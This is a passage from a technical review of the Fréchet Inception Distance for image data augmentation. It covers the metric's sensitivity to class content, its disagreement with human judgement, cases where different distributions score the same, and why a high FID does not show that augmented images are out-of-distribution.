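Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that a single affine transformation maps Inception's pooled features to its ImageNet class scores. An image with feature vector $x$ has scores $Wx+b$, where training has fixed the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. A set of images with feature mean $m$ and covariance $S$ therefore has scores with mean $Wm+b$ and covariance $WSW^\top$, so matching the mean and covariance of the features also matches those of the scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance from both features and class scores for successive snapshots of a generator in training, and the two distances were almost perfectly correlated.

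They also examined which parts of a picture affect FID most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and traced the gradient of FID back to the 8-by-8 grid before the pooling layer. For generated portraits, the most sensitive regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the network responds to whatever resembles one of its classes, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. ImageNet does have several classes of cat, and in cat pictures the sensitive regions covered the animal much better. As a check, the researchers added noise to either the more or the less sensitive half of each picture, and FID rose more when the noise was in the more sensitive half.

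An augmentation's FID may therefore depend on which part of the image it changes. Cutout and CutMix place their patches at random, so the effect of position averages out over a large set. A version that always left the main object uncovered could get a lower FID than one that always covered it, even with patches of the same size.

### Changing FID through class content alone

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then lowered the FID of a generator, StyleGAN2, by changing only which of its images they included. In the first test, they used Inception to predict a class for each real image, then selected generated images so that each predicted class had the same count in both sets. FID fell by 8.4% to 11.3% on five datasets. The Fréchet distance computed with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, fell by at most 2.1%.

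The second test started with a pool of five times as many images as needed. Each image had a weight, and these weights were adjusted to minimise FID, then used as probabilities for drawing the final set.

| Dataset | FID, random images | FID, selected images | Fall in FID | Fall in distance with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | 66.4% | 4.3% |
| Cats (LSUN) | 8.25 | 3.05 | 63.0% | 10.7% |
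| Cars (LSUN) | 5.65 | 2.11 | 62.7% | 5.4% |
| Places (LSUN) | 12.96 | 3.59 | 72.3% | 11.1% |
| Dogs (AFHQ-v2) | 10.25 | 5.92 | 42.2% | 4.9% |

The selected images did not look clearly better, although a 60% fall in FID would normally count as a breakthrough in image generation. Among the faces, the highest-weighted images had visible faults about as often as the lowest-weighted ones.

Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, produced a large change in FID using only real photographs. They drew 50,000 ImageNet photographs and increased the share belonging to one group of 100 classes from 10% to 90%, while keeping all 1,000 classes in the set. FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64. The higher value exceeds the 24.02 that Addepalli and colleagues found for crops and flips on CIFAR-10, although values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

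The team should therefore check that each augmented set has the same class proportions as its reference. Crops and colour changes preserve them, but a set of generated pictures may not. If the proportions differ, the team can resample one set to match the other. Filtering can cause a similar problem. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that FID becomes unreliable when researchers use an ImageNet classifier to select training images or guide a generator. If the team uses such a classifier to discard generated pictures, it should report the FID before and after.

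### Disagreement with human judgement

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared FID with the judgement of more than 1,000 paid participants. Each participant saw one image at a time, either from the training data or from one of 41 generators, and judged whether it was real. Each generator's score was the share of wrong answers. FID correlated strongly with this error rate on only one of the four datasets, CIFAR-10. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the datasets, but GANs often had lower FIDs. Differences in the variety of the images did not explain this mismatch. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large image collection without labels, greatly improved the agreement.

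The features seem to cause more of this disagreement than the Gaussian summary does. For any given network, Stein and colleagues got nearly the same ranking from the Fréchet distance as from a kernel-based distance that does not assume Gaussian features. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected images to lower FID, a kernel-based distance that takes all moments into account also fell, by at least 86%.

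More recent results are less clear about whether replacing the Inception features helps. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, measured agreement with human ratings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For FID it was 0.771 on a benchmark with six generators and 0.648 on one with nine generators and a set of real images. Switching to DINO features lowered the first correlation to 0.657 and raised the second to 0.782. With so few items to rank, a change of one or two places can cause differences of this size.

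Realism also differs somewhat from what the team wants to measure, which is how far augmentation moves the training set. A crop with a black border still shows the same object, although nobody would think it was a real photograph. Almost everyone would accept a mirrored photograph as real, whether or not its features had moved. Disagreement with human judgement is a reason to doubt that Inception features capture what people notice, but an augmentation distance doesn't have to predict whether people think a picture is real.

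Jia and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the training objective. A network trained for recognition learns to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that do not affect the class, so its features carry less information about appearance. A replacement network can have a similar weakness, because some networks, as Stein and colleagues note, are trained to give altered copies of the same picture similar features, which makes them less sensitive to those alterations. Such a network could give crops and colour changes a low distance because its developers used the same operations in training. The team should check which operations were used to train a network before replacing Inception with it.

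### Medical, drawn and stylised images

FID is still the measure most often reported for synthetic medical images, according to *M3-Score* (2026), even though Inception was trained on everyday photographs. On a lung scan, its features probably respond to accidental resemblances, as they do to seat belts and bow ties in portraits. An augmentation that erased a small tumour might therefore change FID far less than one that altered the border of the scan. CLIP does not fully solve this problem, because it was also trained mostly on natural images. A network trained on similar scans would be a better choice, and the result should be called a Fréchet distance instead of an FID.

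Drawings have similar problems. Jia and colleagues found that FID's agreement with human ratings dropped markedly on sketches and collages.

ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, and style transfer replaces texture. A heavily stylised set is therefore likely to have a high FID even if people can still recognise every object. An augmentation that kept the texture but rearranged parts of the picture might have a lower FID, partly because the pooling layer averages over positions. A ranking by FID therefore favours geometric augmentations over style transfer, compared with a ranking by whether people can still recognise the objects.

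### Different distributions with an FID of zero

Better features would not remove the loss from the Gaussian summary. Vashist and colleagues show this with two simple distributions. Suppose that every feature follows a standard normal distribution in the original set and a uniform distribution between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$ in the augmented set, and that the features are independent. Both distributions have mean 0. The variance of a uniform distribution is its squared width divided by 12, which here is

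$$\frac{(2\sqrt{3})^2}{12}=1 .$$

Both sets therefore have the same mean and the same covariance matrix, and the FID between them is exactly 0.

The sets are nevertheless far apart. A standard normal value falls outside the uniform range about 8.3% of the time, so a typical original image would have about 170 of its 2,048 features outside the range that the augmented set can produce. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the actual distributions is $2-2\sqrt{3/\pi}$, or about 0.046, for each feature, and about 93 over all 2,048 features. FID is a lower bound on this distance and equals 0 here.

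Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that every distribution with some spread shares its mean and covariance with at least one other distribution, so FID cannot tell the two apart. Chen also made a set of artificial feature vectors that fall into two clusters but match the mean and covariance of real CIFAR features. With 25,000 vectors per set, the FID between the artificial and real features was 2.00, compared with 1.99 between two samples of real features. A team comparing these values would conclude that nothing had changed. A test that uses more than the two moments told the sets apart in all 20 repetitions, with only 2,000 vectors per set.

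Real Inception features are not Gaussian either. According to Lee and Kim, Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) found that the features of standard image datasets fail tests of normality. This is unsurprising for a dataset like CIFAR-10, because features that separate classes tend to form clusters. However, with large samples these tests can detect even small departures from a Gaussian, so a failed test does not show how much the information left out by the mean and covariance matters for a ranking.

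### When a stronger distortion lowers FID

According to Lee and Kim, Jayasumana and colleagues found that making a distortion stronger could lower FID. Chen reports controlled tests in which FID stayed flat or fell as the data moved further from the original.

An example with one feature shows how the Gaussian summary can cause this. Suppose that the feature $x$ is 1 for half of the original images and −1 for the other half, as it might be if it separated vehicles from animals. An augmentation of strength $s$ changes it to

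$$\tilde{x}=(1-s)\,x+s\,n ,$$

where $n$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The mean remains 0, and the variance is $(1-s)^2+s^2$. The last column of the table gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the actual distributions.

| Strength $s$ | Variance | FID | Actual squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.086 | 0.333 |
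| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.044 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.404 |

Up to a strength of 0.5, the augmentation pulls the two groups together faster than the noise spreads them out, so variance falls and FID rises. Beyond 0.5, the noise restores the lost variance and FID falls. At full strength, FID is 0 even though nothing is left of the original feature. In practice, noise usually shifts the average of many features too, which raises the mean term. This may be why FID rose with every increase in noise in Heusel and colleagues' test.

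FID can also miss part of the change that Mixup makes to clustered features, even when the features respond linearly to blending. If the team averages pairs of original values in the same example, half of the results are 0, a value that no original has. The actual squared distance is 0.5, but the FID is again only 0.086.

The network can also cause a fall in FID. A feature that responds to fine texture might increase under mild noise and decrease when stronger noise hides the texture. In that case the mean itself moves away and comes back, so the team would need different features to detect the change.

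If FID still falls with increasing strength in a larger sample, it cannot rank the strengths. Comparisons between augmentations at a single strength also become doubtful, because a strong augmentation past its peak can have a lower FID than a mild one. Choosing strengths so that two augmentations have equal FIDs doesn't solve the problem, because two strengths of the same augmentation can have the same FID. In the table, strengths 0.25 and 0.75 both have an FID of 0.044. Plotting the mean term and the total variance $\operatorname{Tr}(S_2)$ against strength can show whether restored variance is why FID falls.

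### Splitting FID by direction

The total FID doesn't show which features changed. Lee and Kim split it into contributions from different directions in feature space. They start from the transport map $T$, which moves the first fitted Gaussian onto the second at the lowest cost. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the directional Fréchet distance is the average squared movement along that direction:

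$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]=w^\top M w,\qquad M=dd^\top+(I-A)\,S_1\,(I-A).$$

Here $d=m_2-m_1$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $A$ is the matrix in the formula for $T$. The first part of $M$ comes from the means and the second from the covariances. The contributions along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the FID. The eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that contribute most.

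In the earlier worked example with an FID of 2, the first feature contributes the whole distance. In the example where the correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8, $M$ has 0.8 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so each feature contributes half of the FID of 1.6. Yet each feature has the same mean and variance in both sets, so comparing the distributions one feature at a time would miss the whole change. Lee and Kim prove that such a comparison never gives more than the directional distance and may give less.

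They applied the method to images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from COCO captions in 50 sampling steps. The FID against COCO was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24.0% of it, or about 3.5 points. The next two directions accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

To interpret these directions, Lee and Kim wrote pairs of opposite descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each pair, they used CLIP to rank the COCO images by which description they matched better. The concept's direction was the difference in average Inception features between the top and bottom 10% of images. The leading direction mostly matched the one for simplicity of composition, and 85% of its contribution came from the shift in the mean towards simpler pictures.

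This direction accounted for two thirds of the net rise in FID between 15 and 50 sampling steps. The 440 or so leading directions together accounted for 162% of that rise, and decreases along the remaining directions offset the excess. The label "composition" is only approximate, because the direction for composition itself carried 10.9% of the FID and about two fifths of the rise, much less than the leading direction named after it.

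### A proposal for finding the source of an augmentation's FID

The team could use this method to test whether an augmentation's FID comes mainly from brightness, composition or texture. Lee and Kim did not test training augmentations, but they did something similar with video in one experiment. They distorted real clips in known ways, found the directions along which the clips moved most, and measured how much of another set's distance lay along those directions.

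For AutoAugment on CIFAR-10, the procedure could be:

1. Make three test sets from the originals. One changes only brightness, one changes composition by zooming in on part of the picture, and one changes texture by blurring.
2. Compute $M$ between the originals and each test set at several strengths, average the results for each kind of change, and keep the ten leading eigenvectors.
3. Compute $M$ between the originals and the AutoAugment images, add up its directional distances over each group of ten eigenvectors, and divide each sum by the FID.
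4. Repeat the third step with two disjoint samples of originals to see what shares sampling error alone produces.

If the brightness directions accounted for 60% of the FID and the other two groups for 10% each, changes in brightness would be the likely main source. The groups can overlap, so their shares may add up to more than 100%, as some did in Lee and Kim's video experiment. The team can remove the overlap from one of two groups and recompute the shares. If the result depends on which group it adjusts, Inception features do not separate the two causes well.

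Each test set also has to change only one property, as far as possible. Zooming in on a 32-pixel image blurs it, for example, so the composition set would also change texture. Texture needs its own test set in any case, because Lee and Kim's 24 concepts include brightness and composition but not texture. The mean and covariance parts should be reported separately, because an augmentation that brightens half of the images and darkens the other half may leave the average features almost unchanged and affect mainly their spread. The method uses the same features and moments as FID, so it can explain a high FID but cannot reveal a change that FID misses.

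### Where FID still works well

Despite their results, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider high FID values a fairly reliable sign of failed training, and find that improvements in FID from simple changes, such as adjusting a training setting, generally correspond to better images. They see the main risk in comparing very different generators or training methods. By analogy, FID should work better for comparing strengths of one augmentation than for comparing Mixup with AutoAugment. The 2017 disturbance experiment also supports using it to compare strengths.

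FID also responded correctly to several changes that Vashist and colleagues made to sets of 50,000 real photographs. When they reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 100, FID rose from 0.76 to 7.80, 17.66 and 35.46. When they replaced photographs with copies of others until only 10,000 distinct ones remained, FID rose steadily to 3.47. When they made the class proportions unequal, FID rose sharply, while a widely used measure of coverage improved slightly even though most classes had become rarer.

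FID is also quick to compute once the features are available. Vashist and colleagues needed about 8 seconds on one graphics processor to compare two sets of 10,000 images and 26 seconds for two sets of 100,000. This makes it practical to compute FID for every augmentation strength and every repeated draw. An unexpectedly high value for a mild augmentation can also reveal a software error, such as swapped colour channels, before any classifier is trained.

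## From a high FID to a claim of out-of-distribution data

The argument from a high FID to the benefits of out-of-distribution (OOD) training data makes four statements, each meant to follow from the one before:

1. The augmented set has a high FID to the original set.
2. The two sets have different distributions.
3. The augmented images are out-of-distribution.
4. Training on them teaches a model to handle unfamiliar data.

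Inferring different distributions from a high FID is sound if sampling error and image processing can't explain the value. The next step, to OOD images, is invalid because a set can differ from the original even if none of its images are unusual. The last step is a claim about training, so testing it requires training experiments and test data.

### From a high FID to different distributions

The true FID between identical distributions is 0, so a true FID above 0 proves that the distributions differ. To conclude this from a measured FID, the team also needs a baseline FID and a check that both sets were resized and compressed the same way.

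But this conclusion is weak, because almost any augmentation changes the distribution, and a large enough sample will reveal the change. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that, for most datasets and models, 50 adversarial images were enough for a statistical test to detect in all 200 repetitions that they did not come from the clean distribution. Adversarial images keep their labels, so they are not OOD in the sense of showing a new class. *USAD* (2026) also tests whether a whole set of images follows the same distribution as a clean reference set. Such a test can detect a difference without identifying which images are unusual.

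Reference values help show how large a difference an FID represents. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) reports each FID beside two others, one between two batches of scans from the same class and one between healthy scans and real pathological ones. A generated batch that reaches the second value is as far from the healthy scans, by FID, as the real pathological scans are. But it may not resemble disease, since blurring healthy scans enough might produce the same FID.

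### Why different sets need not contain unusual images

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the original set, and compare three altered sets.

In the first set, 1% of the images change drastically, so that their feature values centre on 10 with the same spread as before, and the rest stay as they were. The mean of the set rises to 0.1. By the formula for partly augmented sets, the variance rises to $1+0.01\times0.99\times10^2=1.99$. The FID is

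$$0.1^2+\big(\sqrt{1.99}-1\big)^2\approx 0.18 .$$

In the second set, every feature value rises by 0.5. The spread is unchanged, so the FID is $0.5^2=0.25$.

The third set keeps only the half of the original images whose values are closest to the mean. A generator that produced only typical pictures would have a similar effect. The mean stays at 0, but the variance falls to about 0.14, which gives an FID of about 0.39.

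| Altered set | Mean | Variance | FID | Images more than 5 standard deviations from the original mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of images moved by 10 | 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.18 | 1% |
| All images moved by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.0003% |
| Most typical half only | 0 | 0.14 | 0.39 | None |

The only set with real outliers has the lowest FID, and the set with the highest FID consists entirely of ordinary originals.

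The Gaussian summary causes only part of the problem. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the actual distributions is about 0.55 for the set with outliers and 0.25 for the shifted set, which ranks them as expected. But if only 0.4% of the images are outliers, this distance falls to about 0.20, below that of the shifted set. Any distance that averages over a whole set can be low when outliers are rare enough.

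FID also does not scale a shift in the mean by the original spread. Moving the mean by one unit in any direction adds 1 to the mean term. If the original standard deviation in that direction is 2, the images have moved by half a standard deviation and most still look ordinary, but if it is 0.1, they have moved by ten and almost all are outliers.

Small shifts in many features can add up to a large one. If 2,048 independent features with variance 1 all rose by 0.5, the FID would be 512. Each image would move by about 22.6 standard deviations along the direction of the shift, so a detector that knew the direction could recognise nearly all of them. Even then, the images might be OOD in one sense but not in another, since a faint watermark could make every image recognisable without changing what it shows.

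### Fang and colleagues: substitute data compared by FID

Published values show the same problem. *Mosaicking to Distill* (Fang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) reports an FID of 28.30 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two datasets have no classes in common, so every CIFAR-10 image is OOD for CIFAR-100 in the class sense. Kua and Song report a higher FID, 39.7, for CIFAR-100 images altered with RandAugment, crops and flips, although those images still belong to the original classes. The two papers may have used different software and sample sizes, but an FID threshold that classed CIFAR-10 as OOD would probably class ordinary augmented images as OOD too.

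Fang and colleagues studied distillation from a larger network to a smaller one when the larger network's training images are no longer available. Their larger networks had trained on CIFAR-100, and the smaller ones had to learn from substitute images. Their method, MosaicKD, trains a generator to make images that the larger network confidently assigns to CIFAR-100 classes and whose small patches resemble those of the substitute images. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-100 over five pairs of networks.

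| Substitute data | FID to CIFAR-100 | Ordinary distillation | MosaicKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.30 | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 41.41 | 38.2% | 66.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 148.94 | 26.6% | 41.4% |

FID was useful here for comparing whole datasets, and accuracy fell as FID rose. But three datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, and they differ in many ways besides their distance from CIFAR-100.

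Fang and colleagues also computed FID for patches of different sizes. For all three datasets, single-pixel patches had the lowest FID, but larger patches gave the best accuracy. With CIFAR-10 as the substitute, one pair of networks reached 52.2% accuracy with single pixels (FID 2.43) and 61.0% with 8-pixel patches (FID 16.82). Single pixels match closely because they carry only colour, so their low FID does not reflect the structure the small network has to learn.

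The paper comes closest to the invalid step when it discusses FIDs for separate classes. The larger network assigns some CIFAR-10 images to CIFAR-100 classes, and Fang and colleagues take the large FID as a sign that these images "may still belong to outliers". This is right for CIFAR-10, but it follows from the class labels, not from the FID. The FIDs for separate classes are also unreliable because small samples raise FID, most of all for classes to which the larger network assigns few substitute images. MosaicKD's images are spread more evenly over the classes, so part of their lower FID for rare classes may come from larger samples.

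Fang and colleagues picked out individual OOD images with a different measure, one that scores each image separately. Because ImageNet and Places365 contain some pictures that fit CIFAR-100 classes, the researchers kept the 50,000 images from each for which the larger network's predictions were most uncertain. However, this cut-off is a fixed number of images, with no comparison to how uncertain the network is about real CIFAR-100 photographs. A blurred picture of a familiar object could also make the network uncertain.

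### Unfamiliar training images and unfamiliar test images

Even if augmented images are out-of-distribution, training on them may not help a model with other unfamiliar images. The benefit depends on how the augmented images relate to the test images, which FID doesn't measure when it compares the augmented set with the original.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noisy training images fell, the distance between the average features of the training alterations and those of the test noise grew in proportion, but the test error stayed low until almost no noisy images were left. They suggest that networks can learn from rare examples, so a few relevant images are enough.

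They therefore proposed measuring the distance from the average test corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error for 12 of 15 corruptions. They also made new corruptions unlike the usual ones, and augmentations designed for robustness worked much less well on these. Training on altered images therefore helped mainly with similar alterations, not with unfamiliar data in general.

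### Zhou and colleagues: augmentation as an OOD data generator

In *On-Device Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used augmentation as what they call an "OOD data generator". They distilled a ResNet50 into a much smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small, by training it to imitate the ResNet50 on strongly augmented images as well as on the usual training images. They wanted the augmented images to diverge from the support of the training distribution without being completely disjoint from it.

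Their benchmark consists of seven image collections. Within each class, they grouped the photographs by visual context, such as background or viewpoint, and split the groups evenly between the training and test sets. The small network therefore had to recognise the classes in contexts it had not seen in training.

Zhou and colleagues chose the augmentation by accuracy. A weighted average of a Mixup image and a CutMix image worked best, raising average accuracy from 47.4% with ordinary distillation to 50.5%. Using it only in the part of training that uses class labels gave 48.7%, so most of the gain came from imitating the larger network on the augmented images. Choosing the augmentation on the benchmark may have inflated the gain slightly, but accuracy also rose by more than 3 points on two other benchmarks.

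Most of the other augmentations also helped, but Gaussian noise and adversarial gradients did not. Adversarial gradients did worst because, Zhou and colleagues explain, they produce images near the larger network's decision boundary, where its predictions are confused and not worth imitating.

In another experiment, they cut each picture into patches and shuffled them. Accuracy was 48.3% with 4 patches, 46.9% with 16 and 40.5% with 64. They attribute the decline to moving further from the training distribution. Images from entirely different datasets also gave worse results than ordinary distillation, although these images were the most likely to be OOD.

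Zhou and colleagues did not measure the distance between the augmented images and the originals, with FID or any other metric. Computing FID for each number of patches would test part of their explanation. The outcome isn't obvious, because Inception's pooling layer hides some of the rearrangement, while the seams between patches add new edges. Even if FID rose steadily with the number of patches, that would not show that distance caused the loss of accuracy. Shuffling 64 patches also destroys the shape of the object, which could explain the loss equally well.

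The claim that the images are OOD also rests on an assumption. Zhou and colleagues say that Mixup and CutMix can produce images that belong to no existing class, but they did not check how many do. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, formally assume something similar: a blend of images from two classes belongs to neither class if neither image dominates. That is plausible for equal blends, but when $\alpha$ is small, most Mixup images are nearly copies of one photograph and probably still show its class.

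### RODEO: outliers that are near and varied

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) wanted outliers to train a detector, a network that separates ordinary images from unusual ones. In *RODEO*, they argue that these outliers should be close to the original images, varied, and clearly different in content. A lower FID is therefore better for their purpose, which reverses the usual inference.

They give a simple mathematical reason. Suppose the original images and the outliers form two Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1, so the best boundary lies halfway between them. If the training outliers are 10 units from the originals, the boundary is at 5 units. The detector then misses about 84% of test outliers centred 4 units away in the same direction, because they fall on the originals' side of the boundary. If the training outliers are only 4 units away, the boundary is at 2 units and the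 detector misses about 2%. The distant training outliers have an FID of 100 and the near ones have an FID of 16, so the set with the higher FID produces a much worse detector.

Variety matters because the test outliers could lie in any direction. Mirzaei and colleagues compare a single tight cluster of training outliers with many tight clusters spread evenly over a sphere around the originals. In the worst case, a detector trained on the single cluster is wrong half the time, while one trained on the sphere makes no errors. Yet both sets have the same FID, $r^2$, if the clusters have almost no spread and lie at distance $r$ from the originals. This value comes entirely from the mean term for the single cluster and entirely from the covariance term for the sphere.

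To reward both closeness and variety, Mirzaei and colleagues combine FID with density, which is high when generated images cluster around real ones, and coverage, the share of real images with a generated image nearby:

$$\mathrm{FDC}=\log\!\left(1+\frac{\text{density}\times\text{coverage}}{\mathrm{FID}}\times10^4\right).$$

RODEO makes outliers by adding noise to original images and steering a diffusion model towards related but different descriptions, such as "nail" for a picture of a screw. For CIFAR-10, these outliers have an FID of 145, a density of 0.87 and a coverage of 0.64, which gives an FDC of 3.67.

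The table compares RODEO with other sources of training outliers when one CIFAR-10 class counts as ordinary and the other nine as unusual. The detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random outlier as more unusual than a random ordinary image. A detector that guesses would have an AUROC of 50%.

| Source of training outliers | FDC | AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
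| RODEO | 3.67 | 87.4% | 70.2% |
| Mixup with ImageNet photographs | 3.34 | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 3.21 | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Diffusion model stopped early in training | 0.68 | 29.5% | 15.5% |
| Dream-OOD, a text-to-image method | 0.62 | 58.2% | 24.7% |
| GAN images from low-density regions | 0.59 | 67.4% | 38.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.02 | 64.4% | 15.2% |

FDC ranks RODEO first and Mixup second, but the Mixup detector did worse on clean images than one trained on pure noise. This is probably because many Mixup blends consist mostly of an ordinary image, so the detector learns to classify ordinary images as outliers. RODEO's advantage over plain ImageNet photographs is negligible on CIFAR-10. It is much larger on Covid-19 scans, which are very different from ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 79.6% compared with 62.7%.

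A high FDC does not show that a set contains outliers. A fresh sample of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs would have a density and coverage close to 1. With the baseline FID of 8.1 that Bińkowski and colleagues found, its FDC would be about 7.1, far above RODEO's. A few atypical originals can also make FDC too high. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reports a density of 2.47 for one set of generated CIFAR-10 images. Four unusual real photographs each had more than 10,000 generated images in their neighbourhoods, while 48,373 others had none.

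RODEO therefore needs a separate filter that checks each image individually. CLIP scores how well each generated picture matches the name of the original class, and the filter discards pictures that match too well. The threshold is the average match between ImageNet photographs and the names of wrong classes. This is strict, since roughly half of all clearly mismatched pictures would probably score above the average and be discarded. The filter, not FID or FDC, provides the evidence that the remaining pictures differ in content.

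### The evidence an OOD claim needs

A team that claims an augmentation produces OOD data should first say what it means by the term, because each meaning requires a different measurement. If OOD means low density, the team needs a model of how common each kind of image is. If it means outside the support, the distance to the nearest original image is a reasonable start, although the process that produced the originals may also produce images that are missing from a finite sample. If it means a change of class, people or a reliable classifier must judge whether the image still shows one of the training classes.

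The claim then needs a score for each image. *CSI* (Tack, Mo et al., 2020) multiplies the similarity between an image's features and those of the nearest training image by the length of the image's feature vector, and treats a low score as a sign that the image is OOD. It measures the "OOD-ness" of a transformation as the AUROC for separating transformed images from originals. The values ranged from 69.2% to 85.2%, so even the most distinctive transformation left considerable overlap. The result also depends on the dataset, since rotation hardly changes a collection of textures.

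Like FID, this score depends on the choice of network. The network that Tack and colleagues use would probably score the alterations used in its own training as ordinary. The team should also check that its score separates images known to be OOD in the chosen sense from ordinary ones. For the class sense, the team could check a CIFAR-10 score on CIFAR-100 photographs.

Finally, the score needs a threshold based on original images. Yao and colleagues describe the usual choice, which accepts about 95% of them and flags the rest. The team should set the threshold on originals that it neither augmented nor used to build the score. Otherwise, the reference contains the source of each augmented image, which makes that image look too familiar.

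A single threshold can still mislead. In the one-feature example, a threshold that flags the 5% of originals furthest from the mean flags about 6% of the set with real outliers and 8% of the slightly shifted set. A stricter threshold that flags only 0.1% of originals flags 1.1% of the set with outliers and 0.3% of the shifted set, so the set with outliers now has the larger share, as expected. Neither threshold flags any of the set of typical images. Reporting the flagged share at several thresholds, next to the share for untouched originals, shows whether an augmentation produces a few extreme images or moves many images slightly.

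## Whether FID predicts accuracy

A team that has ranked four versions of CIFAR-10 by FID may hope that the ranking also predicts accuracy. This raises two separate questions: whether a trained classifier makes more mistakes on images further from its training set, and whether such images are worse to train on. The answers can differ. In the Cutout experiment by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, a network trained on clean images made more mistakes on Cutout images, but those images were useful for training.

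### A trained classifier on shifted images

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on an unlabeled test set. Their main classifier, a ResNet-50, sorted COCO photographs into 12 classes. They made 1,600 altered sets from separate COCO photographs. For each set, they cut out the objects, put them on a new background and applied three of six operations, such as rotation and changes of brightness. Because the objects kept their labels, Deng and Zheng could measure the classifier's true accuracy on every altered set.

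They then computed the Fréchet distance between each altered set and the training set. The features came from the second-to-last layer of the classifier itself, so this distance is not an FID. Its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91, so accuracy fell quite reliably as distance grew. A digit classifier trained on MNIST gave about the same correlation over its own altered sets.

Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line to the altered sets to predict accuracy on real datasets from distance alone. They also trained a small neural network that took the distance, the feature means and a summary of the covariances as inputs.

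| Test set | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.46% | 26.28% | 27.52% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.08% | 50.14% | 64.11% |
| Pascal | 86.13% | 83.87% | 87.76% |
| ImageNet | 88.83% | 83.19% | 91.82% |
| Caltech | 93.40% | 79.77% | 89.39% |

The straight line predicted an accuracy almost 14 points too low on Caltech. It also ranked the three photograph collections in reverse order. Because the line slopes downwards, it predicted the lowest accuracy on Caltech, which was furthest from COCO, and the highest on Pascal, which was closest. The classifier actually did best on Caltech and worst on Pascal.

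Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech photographs have simple backgrounds and prominent objects, which make them easy to classify but very different from the busy scenes in COCO. The problem could hardly have shown up in the altered sets, because pasted backgrounds and distortions mostly make pictures harder to classify, so distance and difficulty rose together.

A classifier with a single feature shows that the same Fréchet distance can accompany either a rise or a fall in accuracy. Suppose cars have values around 1 and ships around −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the classifier separates them at 0. It is right 97.7% of the time. If the class averages move apart to 1.5 and −1.5, accuracy rises to 99.9%. If they move together to about 0.42 and −0.42, accuracy falls to 80%. The Fréchet distance from the original set is about 0.21 in both cases, because the standard deviation of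 the whole set rises by 0.46 in the first and falls by 0.46 in the second. The neural network in Deng and Zheng's experiment could use the direction of the change as well as its size, which probably explains its better prediction for Caltech.

Deng and Zheng also tested a method that uses only the classifier's confidence, predicting accuracy as the share of images whose highest class probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, its typical error on the three photograph collections was 1.49 points, compared with 8.62 for the straight line. On the two collections of digits, its error was 18.11 points, compared with 9.87 for the line. Without labels, there is no way to tell which threshold will work.

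Later researchers have used the Fréchet distance as a baseline. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, compared their own measure with it and five others on synthetically shifted versions of three image datasets and one text dataset. They compute an "energy" for each image, which is low when the classifier gives at least one class a high score. Their measure increases as the energies in a set become more uneven. They report that its rank correlations with accuracy exceeded 0.98 for images and that it outperformed every earlier measure that needs no extra training, including the Fréchet distance.

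Peng and colleagues also object that Deng and Zheng's approach needs the training set for every evaluation. This is a minor problem for the distance itself, since a saved mean and covariance matrix can replace the training set. A more important limitation is that high correlations on synthetic shifts do not show whether a measure would also work in a case like Caltech.

None of these results shows that distances based on Inception features predict accuracy equally well. The PerC-AL attack made a classifier misclassify most images while barely changing FID. If the team wants to estimate its own classifier's accuracy, it should use that classifier's features and treat the estimate as a warning to check some labelled images.

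### The case for training on close images

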